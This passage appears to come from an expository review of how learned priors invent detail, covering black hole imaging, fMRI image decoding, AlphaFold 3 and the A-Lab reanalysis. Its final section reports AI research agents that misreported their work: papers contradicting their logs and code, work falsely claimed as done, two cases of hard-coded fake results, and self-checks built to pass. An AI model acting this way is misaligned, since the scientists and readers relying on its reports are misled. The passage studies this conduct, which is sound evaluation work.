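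The ring's width and the darkness of its centre changed with the prior, so the images are weak evidence about either. The thinnest ring came from the prior whose training images had the thinnest rings. That prior also gave error bars on the diameter less than half as wide as those from the prior trained on everyday objects. The extra precision came from the training set, so it is justified only if M87 resembles the simulations in that set.

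The diameter holds up better than the width because it determines where the signal falls to zero. For a thin, even ring of diameter d, the signal at a separation of ρ wavelengths is proportional to the Bessel function J₀(πdρ), which is zero when dρ is about 0.77 and again at 1.76. M87's signal nearly vanishes at 3.4 and 8.3 billion wavelengths, which correspond to diameters of 46 and 44 µas. Blurring the ring does not move these zeros. It weakens the signal at wide separations, but so do calibration errors, which makes the width harder to measure. The reconstructed diameters are slightly smaller, as expected, because blur pulls the measured diameter inwards. A disc or a pair of blobs can produce similar zeros, so the zeros indicate the size of a ring without proving that there is one.

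Swapping the prior does not test assumptions that all the priors share. All four priors covered a field only 128 µas wide. Feng and colleagues had also darkened the edges of the face and everyday-object pictures so that each showed a compact object in the middle. The experiment therefore answers the suspicion that software trained or tuned on black holes produced the ring, but not Miyoshi and colleagues' objection to the narrow field.

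### Later observations

New measurements can test that objection because they leave different gaps. The Event Horizon Telescope observed M87 again in 2018 with an extra telescope in Greenland. Dahale and colleagues (2025) applied five imaging methods to those data and consistently found a slightly elliptical ring. Some of the old gaps remained because the other sites were largely the same. But if the exact pattern of gaps in 2017 had produced the ring, the ring would have been less likely to reappear.

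NAOJ's *M87\* One Year Later* reports that the brightest part of the ring had moved since 2017 and attributes this to turbulent gas. A change in coverage, the set of telescope separations observed, could also make it appear to move. The collaboration had checked for this with a smaller shift between 6 and 11 April 2017. It made new images using only the telescope separations common to both days, and the shift remained.

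A different network observed M87 in 2018 at a longer wavelength. Lu and colleagues used CLEAN and self-calibration on those data with a wide field of view and recovered a ring together with the jet. This is stronger evidence than another analysis of the 2017 data, because the gaps were different and the field was wider. Miyoshi's group reads the image differently. *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), a follow-up to their first paper, compares Lu's image with the core and knots that the group had reconstructed from the 2017 data. It concedes that no earlier or independent observation had shown that structure, which had rested only on its fit to those data. A ring of about 40 µas is the better-supported explanation on present evidence, but its width and fine structure are still uncertain.

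The dispute also covers Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A*, argue that its ring is also an artifact of sparse coverage. According to heise online's *Allegedly faulty image of Sagittarius A*, the collaboration rejected the criticism and said the group was wrong to call the collaboration's methods untested. A learned prior would be riskier here than for M87. Doboszewski and Elder point out that no single simulation reproduces everything astronomers have observed about Sagittarius A\*, so the true object may lie outside any training set built from simulations.

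By July 2026 the collaboration had not used machine learning in its official imaging papers, although it had a backlog of data. An image of M87 published in 2025 came from 2021 observations. Doboszewski and Elder think learned methods could safely speed up repeat observations at a resolution already achieved, where astronomers can compare the results with those of older software. Finer detail needs new measurements. Proposed extensions would add ground telescopes, observe at shorter wavelengths and put a telescope in orbit, which would record some of the Fourier components that PRIMO had to infer.

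## Images decoded from brain activity

Since 2023, several groups have published near-photographic pictures that seem to show what a person in a brain scanner was looking at. Unlike the astronomers who imaged M87, these researchers know the true picture, because they chose it. But the usual scores mostly measure whether a result shows the right kind of thing, and an image generator can invent the remaining details. Critics argue that some of these pictures contain little information from brain activity beyond a category such as "giraffe" or "tennis".

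### From a scan to a photograph

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Many recent decoding methods use the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains eight people's fMRI responses to photographs, with up to 30,000 responses per person. *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI* (Yıldız and Urgen, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. For one participant, each response is a list of about 15,700 numbers, one for each small block of visually responsive brain tissue.

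Predicting pixels directly would be hopeless, because a small colour picture has nearly 200,000 values and there are only 8,640 training pictures. The pipeline instead predicts two shorter descriptions, which existing networks compute from each picture:

- a layout code of 4,096 numbers, which keeps enough colour and structure to rebuild the picture almost exactly;
- a content code of 1,024 numbers from CLIP, a network that links pictures with text, which mostly reflects what the picture shows.

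A regression learns to predict two codes from the brain response, one for the image's layout and one for its content. The predicted layout code gives a blurry picture, which a text-to-image generator then redraws to match the content code. Only the regression learns from brain data, since the generator learned what photographs look like from other collections.

Two photographs of different dogs in different places have similar content codes. The differences between them therefore lie close to that code's null space, and the generator has to supply them. Yıldız and Urgen measured the effect by generating pictures from each code alone and from both together. The identification score below is how often a computer comparison matched the generated picture to the true picture rather than to one random alternative.

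| Codes predicted from the brain | Pixel correlation with the true picture | Identification (guessing gives 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layout only | 0.455 | 54.8% |
| Content only | 0.148 | 94.8% |
| Both | 0.363 | 93.8% |

The layout-only pictures match the original images most closely pixel by pixel, but they are so blurry that a brown patch might be a dog or a piece of furniture. The content-only pictures get the highest identification score and show sharp objects, but the generator made up how those objects are arranged.

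### Forty kinds of picture

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), by Shirakawa, Kamitani and colleagues, examines two such methods, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. It compares them with iCNN, a method from Kamitani's own laboratory that adjusts a picture until its features in an image-recognition network match those predicted from brain activity.

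The two newer methods produced convincing pictures on NSD but did much worse on Deeprecon, a dataset from Kamitani's laboratory. Deeprecon's test images include photographs from categories absent from its training set, as well as artificial shapes. It has only about 8,000 responses per person, recorded with a weaker scanner, which may explain part of the drop. But the scans do contain usable detail. *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review by Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), cites an earlier iCNN study in which human judges matched reconstructions of Deeprecon's artificial shapes to the right shape 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

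Shirakawa and colleagues then found that the CLIP features of the captions for NSD's pictures formed about 40 clusters, and that a single word such as "airplane" or "giraffe" could describe each one. The test pictures fell largely into the same clusters as the training pictures. For individual test pictures, a similarity search found training pictures with the same subject and a similar composition. A method could therefore do well on NSD by reproducing content from its training data.

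To test this, the researchers removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training set and predicted the features of the test pictures in that cluster. The predictions fell into other clusters. Often none landed nearest the correct cluster, although guessing among the 40 clusters would be right 2.5% of the time. Accuracy was much higher in a control that used the same number of training pictures but left no cluster out.

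The mathematics of linear regression helps explain the failure. If y₁, …, y_N are the features of the training pictures, the prediction for a new scan is

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where the weights m depend on the scan. Suppose the training set contains only giraffes, with features (1, 0, 0), and tennis matches, with features (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has a third feature of 0. If skiing is (0, 0, 1), no scan can lead to it, whatever the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*.

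Real pictures also vary within each cluster, and Zhang and colleagues point out that with enough pictures the sums are not strictly confined in this way. But in practice, the regression penalises large weights to limit the effect of noise, which keeps its predictions near the main directions in which the training features vary.

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. In simulations with 500,000 training samples, Shirakawa and colleagues found that a regression trained on few clusters never identified a new one, while one trained on many identified new clusters as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so a training set does not need an example of everything. In a later analysis announced by Kamitani Lab (2026), Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani found that a small dataset can be enough to reconstruct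 unseen pictures if each image feature depends on only a few brain features.

### Shuffled scans and true features

Takagi and Nishimoto's procedure generates five pictures per scan. Shirakawa and colleagues ran it on shuffled brain data, kept whichever of the five looked most like the test picture, and still got some plausible matches. Their examples show that such matches can occur, but not how often. Picking the best picture does not explain the original numerical scores, because the supplement to Takagi and Nishimoto's *High Resolution Image Reconstruction* (2023) describes averaging the similarity over all five. Takagi and Nishimoto do not appear to have published a direct reply to the critique.

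In another check, Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generator the true features computed from each test picture, as if the brain decoder had been perfect. The two text-guided methods returned pictures that had similar content to the originals but looked clearly different, while iCNN returned close copies. In Brain-Diffuser, the features for the rough first image preserved the original well. The departures came from the CLIP features and the diffusion model, so better brain data could not have corrected them.

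The study covers two methods and one participant from each dataset, and its authors have a stake in the method that did best. But the check with true features needs no brain data, so other groups can easily repeat it.

The same paper explains why people found the pictures persuasive. When realistic images were hard to generate, a realistic result was good evidence that the method had read something from the brain. For example, suppose a fifth of all reconstructions are faithful and all the faithful ones look realistic. If 5% of the unfaithful ones also look realistic, then 83% of the realistic reconstructions are faithful. If a better generator makes 90% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, that share falls to 22%.

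### Choosing the right picture from a few

The most common score, pairwise identification, asks whether a result is more similar to the true picture than to one other picture from the test set. Guessing gives 50%, but that is the wrong baseline for a claim about visual detail. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories and a method recovers only the category. With probability 1/k the other picture belongs to the same category, and the method has to guess. Otherwise it chooses correctly with some probability q. For a large test set, its expected score is

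0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)·q

If the method never confuses two categories, q is 1, and it scores 75% with two categories, 95% with ten and 98.75% with forty.

Yıldız and Urgen's best content decoder scored 98.63% on pairwise identification. If NSD had 40 equal categories, a decoder that recovered only the category would score about the same. On a harder task, finding the right picture among 300, their best decoder succeeded 45.67% of the time and a simpler linear version 17%. With 40 equal categories, each would contain seven or eight of the 300 pictures, so a decoder that recovered only the category would succeed about 13% of the time. This comparison is rough because NSD's categories are not equal in size, but the best decoder probably recovered more than the category.

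Shirakawa and colleagues used a much larger set of candidates, made up of the true picture and all 8,859 training pictures. With the CLIP features that Brain-Diffuser predicted, they identified the true picture almost 0% of the time. The test is severe, since even a decoder that ranked the true picture above 98.63% of the others would on average place about 120 training pictures ahead of it. But some of the features that iCNN uses did moderately well on the same test, so the scans contained finer information that the CLIP features missed.

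### Pictures that people only imagined

Reconstructing an imagined picture is harder than reconstructing a seen one because the brain signal is weaker and nobody else can see the target. Researchers usually ask people to recall a picture they memorised earlier, then compare the reconstruction with that picture. Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported in 2024 that they could reconstruct natural images this way. Their web page *FAQ (English)* gives a pairwise identification score of 75.3%, against 50.3% for iCNN.

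Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reran the published code. They could not consistently match the quality of the showcased pictures, and the original paper's main figures had shown only one participant. They also objected to the scoring, which measured similarity with the same features that the software had optimised. When they reconstructed images using only CLIP features, the results looked unlike the targets, yet identification accuracy was about 75% when measured with CLIP features and close to chance when measured with pixel correlation.

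On an undated web page that does not mention the reanalysis, the team argues that scoring each method by its own similarity measure is the fair way to compare methods. The team adds that human ratings vary between raters and that the reviewers had not asked for them. This scoring does not guarantee a high result, since iCNN scored near chance by its own measure. A score of 75% therefore suggests that the brain data carried some information about the target, but not that the picture resembled it.

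Zhang and colleagues compiled tests in which people judged reconstructions of both seen and imagined pictures. In each test, the wrong option was a reconstruction that the same software had made from a different brain pattern. For MindEye2, a more complex decoder, accuracy on detailed scenes fell from 90.56% for seen pictures to 64.83% for imagined ones. On simple shapes it fell from 75.54% to 50.21%, which is chance. A newer method, MIRAGE, lost only 5.9 points overall and reached 78.3% on imagined content. Both options benefited equally from the generator, so the MIRAGE result is good evidence that the scans contributed something.

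It still may not be evidence of detail. The benchmark has 18 items in three sets of six: shapes, scenes and concept words. If the wrong option can come from any set, it belongs to the same set as the target 5 times in 17. A method that recognises only the set would score

1 − 0.5 × 5/17 = 85.3%

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how far a score depends on the brain data. The researcher runs the same trained software on a mismatched scan, with the same random seeds, and calculates

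dependence = (S_real − S_mismatched) / (S_real − S_chance)

where S is the average score. They recommend doing this twice, once with scans from any other picture and once with scans from other pictures in the same category. For example, suppose a method scores 80% with the right scans, 52% with scans from any other picture and 78% with scans from the same category, and chance is 50%. The dependence is 0.93 in the first comparison and 0.07 in the second, so nearly all of the score came from the category.

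Nobody has yet validated the measure on independent data. A positive result within a category also does not show that any particular detail in the picture came from the brain. Zhang and colleagues checked ten imagery studies. One fully reported a suitable control with mismatched or randomised data, and five partly reported one. None reported the check with true features or an analysis of the overlap between training and test sets.

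### Testing what the brain contributed

To show that a method can reconstruct something new, researchers need to remove whole categories from the training set, because a random split leaves similar pictures in the training and test sets. Even this may not be enough, since CLIP and the generator may have learned from NSD's photographs, which come from a public collection. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest testing on pictures that are not available online. Artificial shapes are also useful, because a generator trained on photographs is less likely to guess them.

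A shuffled-input control shows how much of the score remains when the scan is wrong. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) uses one for ten participants, shuffling the predictions among 200 test pictures so that no picture is paired with its own prediction. The same control suits verbalizers, language models that describe another model's internal activations in words. *Neurons++* (2026) also alters the scan or removes the signal from selected brain regions to test how the output changes. If removing the signal from a region that responds to faces leaves a face in the picture unchanged, the generator may have added the face.

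Generator-only baselines put upper and lower limits on the result. Pictures made from the true features show the best the generator could do with a perfect decoder, and *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* also reports these. Pictures made from a blank or average code would show what the generator produces without any information about the target. In all these comparisons, researchers need to decide beforehand how many pictures to make per scan and how to choose among them.

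The controls matter most when nobody knows the true picture. Zhang and colleagues warn against using these images as evidence of what a person remembers or intends, because the best results come from cooperative volunteers, known targets and averages over repeated trials. They also note that if a patient cannot respond, a doctor might take a realistic picture as a sign of awareness when the generator produced most of it.

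## Predicted structures taken for observed ones: AlphaFold 3 and the A-Lab

A structure predictor has no measurement of its object, unlike a decoder of brain scans, which has at least some signal from the picture it tries to reconstruct. AlphaFold 3 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and databases of predicted crystals list many compounds that nobody has made. These predictions are hypotheses, and they can mislead readers who take them for observed structures. They can also mislead when software uses them to interpret the experiments that should test them. Critics say this happened in 2023 at the A-Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory in California.

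### Order in regions that have none

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most such chains fold into a stable shape. Some stretches, called disordered, keep moving and have no fixed structure. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) estimate in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* that disordered proteins make up 30–40% of all human proteins. Experimental structures usually omit disordered stretches because no single set of atomic positions describes them, but a structure predictor has to give coordinates for every atom.

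AlphaFold 2 typically drew disordered regions as long, ribbon-like loops that were easy to recognise. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain that they added random noise to the atomic coordinates of known structures and trained the network to recover the originals. The network learns local details such as bond angles when there is little noise, and has to learn the overall shape when there is a lot.

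Each AlphaFold 3 run produces one specific structure with sharp local geometry, even when the predicted atom positions are uncertain. In a disordered region, it can produce a compact, plausible fold that does not exist. Microscopy networks trained against a discriminator make a similar error when they draw a full atom where the data are ambiguous.

To reduce these errors, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a relative of AlphaFold 2, to the training data. These taught AlphaFold 3 to draw disordered regions as extended loops. Nobody had measured those loops either, but a reader can recognise them as a sign that the region has no fixed structure. They also changed how the software ranks its candidate structures, favouring those with more surface exposed to water, because a false compact fold exposes less. They report that the extra training data greatly reduced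 hallucination on a standard benchmark of disorder, but they still list hallucination among the model's limitations.

### What the confidence scores catch

AlphaFold 3 gives each atom a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately the model has placed it relative to its surroundings. It also outputs a predicted aligned error, which estimates how well the model has placed each part of the structure relative to every other part. To produce these estimates, Abramson and colleagues generated complete structures during training, compared them with the experimental ones and trained a separate part of the network to predict the errors.

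On a set of recently published structures, predictions with higher confidence scores tended to be more accurate. In one complex of several proteins, the model gave high scores to two pairs of chains that it had placed well and its lowest scores to two pairs that it had placed wrongly. Abramson and colleagues say that hallucinated regions also typically receive very low scores. Users who check the scores will therefore usually see a warning. Someone who copies the shape into a figure without the scores may miss the problem, because a false fold can lack the ribbon-like look of an AlphaFold 2 loop.

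The scores have limits. Researchers tested them on structures solved by experiment, so the tests provide little evidence of how reliable the scores are in regions that experiments could not resolve. The model also tends to give a single static shape for a protein that has several. Cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closes when it binds certain drug-like molecules, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. Ten samples of the unbound protein were all closed, so samples can agree with one another and still share an error, as with the two-pixel posterior.

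Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with electron density maps from X-ray crystallography. These maps are closer to the raw measurements than finished atomic models, which already include somebody's interpretation. Many predictions matched the maps closely, but others differed even where the confidence was very high, sometimes in the orientation of whole sections of the protein. The study predates AlphaFold 3, so it does not measure its errors, but it shows that a high confidence score from a non-generative predictor was not a substitute for an experiment either.

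Gopalan and Narayanan tested AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of experimentally determined disorder. They compared each amino acid's pLDDT, the model's confidence score, with its DisProt annotation, and repeated the predictions with different random seeds. The scores disagreed with DisProt for 32% of amino acids, and the study classed 22% of all amino acids as hallucinations. Among amino acids involved in biological processes, 18% were classed as hallucinations. In these cases, the confidence scores failed to warn of the error.

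The 22% also includes cases where the model treated an ordered region as disordered, so it is not a rate of invented folds. The proteins came from a database of disordered proteins, which makes them harder than average for the model. Some disordered regions also fold when they bind a partner, so a confident prediction might correctly describe the bound form. The study is still a reason not to treat a high pLDDT as proof of order.

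### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

According to Chemistry World (2024), a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, originally reported that the A-Lab had run by itself for 17 days at 21 experiments a day. The team said the lab had tried to make 58 compounds and succeeded with 41, all of them new.

The team chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted crystals. It selected compounds listed there as theoretical, meaning they were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of about 200,000 entries. Robots mixed and heated the powdered ingredients and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. Software then checked whether the target had formed and changed the recipe if it had not. If the software wrongly identified the product as the target, it would therefore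 also stop searching for a working recipe.

In powder diffraction, a crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the size and symmetry of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. The forward model is well understood, so software can calculate the pattern for any proposed structure. *Rietveld refinement* then adjusts the structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

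Inferring a structure from its pattern is harder, since different structures can give almost the same pattern. A sample may also contain several compounds, and the peaks of one can hide those of another.

### How a known compound passes for a new one

In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own sites, while in a disordered one the metals are scattered at random over the same sites, as potassium and sodium are in a mixed crystal of their chlorides. Disorder is common but hard to model because the crystal no longer repeats exactly. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, so when chemists already know the disordered form of a compound, the database can list an ordered version that looks new.

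A row of two alternating metals shows how hard the forms can be to tell apart. Let f₁ and f₂ be the strengths with which the metals scatter X-rays, which are roughly proportional to their numbers of electrons. The ordered row produces two kinds of peak:

main peaks ∝ (f₁ + f₂)²

ordering peaks ∝ (f₁ − f₂)²

If the metals are shuffled at random, the main peaks stay the same and the ordering peaks vanish. As in the two-pixel example, there is a sum and a difference. The main peaks depend on the sum of the two metals' electron counts, and the ordering peaks, which reveal the arrangement, depend on the difference. Nickel has 28 electrons and antimony 51, so an ordering peak would be about 8% as high as a main peak. Tin has 50, so an ordering peak for tin and antimony would be about 0.01% as high, and noise would normally hide it. Real crystals also contain oxygen and other atoms, but the same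 principle applies.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found both situations in the A-Lab's results. The predicted form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, with nickel and antimony ordered, should have a very strong peak at 17.9°. The measured pattern lacked this peak and matched a disordered compound reported in 2003. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, ordered and disordered arrangements of tin and antimony give almost identical patterns, and a mixture of the known disordered compound and tin oxide fitted the data well.

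In another case, the A-Lab's scans began at 10°, so they could not record the peak at 9.3° that would be the main sign of order in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄.

### The reanalysis by Leeman and colleagues

Leeman and colleagues reanalysed 43 compounds, the original 41 plus two that the A-Lab team had added with human help. The A-Lab team had classed 36 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 successes.

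| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| Fitted structure different from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted ordering | 24 |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the second and third problems. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel are ordered, which should produce a peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The A-Lab team had fitted the pattern with a disordered version of the structure instead. The original paper disclosed that the team did this when it suspected disorder, but the substitution let the target pass the test whether or not the predicted order was present.

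The size of the repeating unit gives a further clue. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the length of the unit changes almost linearly from 4.1718 Å for pure nickel oxide to 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide. The A-Lab's structure file gives 4.2031 Å, so the share of magnesium among the metals is

(4.2031 − 4.1718) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.74

This is very close to the three-to-one ratio in the recipe. The robot seems to have made a compound with the intended composition, but one from a series that chemists had studied for years.

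Other samples looked like mixtures. The pattern for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had several peaks that the A-Lab's fit did not explain. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two of the starting materials, which suggests that the reaction had not finished.

Their main complaint about method was that the software checked whether the target explained the pattern, but not whether known compounds explained it equally well. This resembles template bias in cryo-EM, with the predicted crystal as the template. A goodness-of-fit score does not solve the problem, because slightly wrong peak shapes can worsen the score as much as a completely unexplained peak, even though the unexplained peak may show that the whole structure is wrong.

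Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had correctly made three of its 58 targets. Other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so none was new.

The reanalysis also has limits. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, estimated the peak shapes and did not claim that their fits were definitive. For many compounds, they suggested known alternatives without fitting them in full. The evidence is stronger for some compounds than for others. The missing peak in the nickel–antimony compound is direct evidence against the predicted structure. For the tin–antimony compound, the data cannot distinguish the ordered form from the known one. Preferring the known form is reasonable there, but the reanalysis shows only that the claim of discovery was unsupported, not that the ordered form was absent.

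### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023, after Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, raised the first objections on X. According to Chemistry World, Ceder posted additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a human could refine the patterns better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His point about the aim supports the experiment as a demonstration of automation but doesn't settle whether the automated identifications were right.

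The journal *Nature* later published a formal correction, which Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates to January 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that they re-examined the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the new analysis. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They also removed a forty-first compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. The paper now counts 36 compounds made. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which left out the partial successes and included the two made with human help.)

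In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues also redefine "new" to mean new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". Dairaghi describes the outcome as a 12% rate of misattribution, or about five of the 41 compounds. But the five include four inconclusive results and one that the authors withdrew for a different reason, so the 12% is not a measured error rate.

The two sides still disagree widely about how many targets the A-Lab made, and part of the reason may be that they differ on what counts as making one. A sample such as Mg₃NiO₄ can count as a success if a disordered version of the right composition is enough, but not if the predicted order is essential. Leeman and colleagues argue for the stricter standard because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Re-examining the same X-ray patterns cannot show whether a sample is ordered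 if its metals have nearly equal numbers of electrons, and chemical analysis cannot either, because the ordered and disordered forms have the same composition. Neutron diffraction can help with some pairs of metals that X-rays barely distinguish, such as nickel and zinc.

The correction concedes the critics' main point about novelty, but the original figure has still spread. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

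### Doubtful predictions and doubtful measurements

AlphaFold 3 invents structure from a prior learned from other proteins, but it labels the result a prediction and usually marks the doubtful parts. Other researchers can test the prediction against data interpreted without the model. Terwilliger and colleagues found that even a confident prediction can disagree with a density map.

The A-Lab's errors are harder to notice because each reported compound came with a real sample and a real diffraction pattern. But the software interpreted the pattern using the predicted structure it was supposed to test, and in many cases did not properly compare the pattern with known alternatives. The paper then reported predicted structures as experimental results, with no direct evidence for their ordering. This is invented evidence even though the false detail came from a database that allowed only ordered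 structures, not from a generative model.

Confidence scores would have helped the A-Lab only if they had measured how much better the proposed structure fit the data than the relevant alternatives did. The ordered tin–antimony structure could get an excellent score on its own, but the disordered structure fits about equally well, so the difference between the two fits would be close to zero.

### Self-driving laboratories in 2025 and 2026

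The A-Lab group has since changed how its software analyzes diffraction patterns. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for every plausible combination of crystals in a sample. It starts with a list of reference structures containing the right elements, then removes duplicates and structures that calculations suggest are too unstable. It then adds one crystal at a time and refines each promising combination against the measured pattern. By default, it stops adding crystals when another improves the fit by less than 2%, or when the combination has five.

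If several combinations fit, Dara ranks and returns them all. For a suspected new solid solution, for example, it can also return a mixture of two known compounds as an alternative explanation. Researchers can then decide between them using expert judgment or another kind of measurement. This addresses the A-Lab's practice of testing the target without serious alternatives, as long as the right alternative is on the reference list.

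Dara does not determine which atoms occupy which sites, so it cannot show whether two metals are ordered. It groups structures with nearly identical diffraction patterns and reports them together, which is more accurate than naming a single structure in a case like tin and antimony.

The laboratory's newer results also come with much more human checking. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,035 reactions that the A-Lab carried out, one for every pair of 46 common ingredients. Dara produced 1,950 candidate interpretations of 1,351 scans, and human experts graded each on a three-point scale. The dataset includes the experts' notes, the failed reactions and the raw patterns, so a critic would no longer have to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs. This checking takes expert time, and Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory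 may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample.

*A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) describes a screening tool for the same step, which compares the peaks of a proposed structure with the measured ones position by position. Its developers warn against reducing the result to one confidence label, because a candidate can match the prominent peaks and leave others unexplained. They also caution that missing peaks do not always rule out a compound, because it may be present in too small a quantity to detect.

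*AutoXRD* (2026) has language models write and run the analysis themselves, with instructions to report uncertainties, physical checks and whatever the fit leaves unexplained. In part of the evaluation, another language model grades the written conclusions, but a fixed calculation scores the numerical answers to the hardest questions.

Automated chemistry has also moved beyond inorganic powders. R&D World reports that a system from OpenAI and Molecule.one improved a coupling reaction used in making drugs. The system combined the language model GPT-5.4, a chemistry agent called Maria and an automated laboratory. Because the laboratory worked with microlitre volumes, human chemists repeated representative reactions by hand at a larger scale, including control runs without the oxidant. Repeating a reaction tests both the chemistry and the software's interpretation of it, while reanalysing an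 old diffraction pattern can test only the interpretation.

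## AI agents that carry out studies and write the papers

The A-Lab's software interpreted measurements, but people wrote the paper about them. A *research agent* is an AI system that does both, planning and running studies and reporting them with little human help. In an October 2026 test, nine such agents wrote 135 papers on open scientific problems. Only 21 passed a research integrity check, and none met the standard of the scientists who set the problems. In most of the integrity failures, the paper did not match the work behind it.

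### From a plan to a manuscript

A research agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, a program that lets the model run commands, edit files and search the web. The model writes a plan, then writes code, runs it, reads the output and fixes errors. The runs save logs and results files to disk. Finally, the model writes the manuscript the way it writes any text, by producing words that are likely to follow the text in its context.

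When an agent writes up its study, nothing forces the manuscript to match the study's files. A study can take thousands of steps, and the model may describe an early experiment without rereading its log. It then relies on its prior, meaning what it learned from other papers about how such studies usually go. If papers in a field usually average over ten random seeds (repeat runs with different starting values), the model may well write "ten seeds" even when the agent ran nine. It can also report a typical accuracy for an experiment that failed, or cite a nonexistent paper with a plausible author, title and year.

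Errors in an agent's paper are easier to catch than errors in an MRI scan. The scanner never recorded the skipped lines of k-space, so nobody can check the image against them. An agent's logs usually record how many seeds it ran, so anyone with the logs can check the number reported in the paper. Missing records are harder to interpret, because the agent may have skipped the experiment or failed to save the result.

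### Fifteen problems from working scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most with present or past ties to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 studies that would follow up their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One is about how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. All 15 need only computation. The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to show. An AI model turned these conditions into detailed checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

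Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and the full list of conditions. It had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, so that it could review and improve its work. It then handed in a paper, its code and its logs, which a grading model judged at three gates:

- *Integrity*: the numbers trace to the logs, the described method matches the code, and the agent did the work it reports.
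- *Completeness*: the submission contains all the required files and records.
- *Scientific bar*: the results meet the scientist's conditions.

Of the 21 papers that passed the integrity gate, GPT-6 Astra wrote eleven, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents had none. One of these papers, by GPT-6 Astra, was also complete, but no paper passed the third gate.

A submission had to meet every criterion at a gate. With about 18 integrity criteria per submission, an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 40% of the time. But a looser rule would not change the results much. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, 31 papers would pass instead of 21, and the same six agents would still have no passing papers. Those agents met only 54% to 67% of the integrity criteria on average.

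The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent falsely reported work as done in 68. The agent faked results outright in only two submissions, writing them directly into the code and presenting them as computed.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 agent runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted weak checks of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It built its completeness check from the script's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished although four planned runs had never started. Comparing two cryo-EM half-maps aligned to the same reference has a similar weakness, because both maps can contain the same errors from that reference.

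Some agents openly reported that they fell short. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset, and also on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, it gave up and wrote the paper around these results, so readers can see that it missed the scientist's target.

### Comparing the grading model with scientists

GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring agent, graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four judgements agreed that it was. To test the grading, Lee and colleagues gave the researchers who wrote the original papers three anonymous AI-written follow-ups each and asked for their opinions. They split the answers into separate criticisms, then checked whether the grading criteria covered each one and, where they did, whether the model's judgement matched.

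| Question to the scientists | Criticisms | Covered by the criteria | Grading model agreed, where covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the paper achieve the proposed follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
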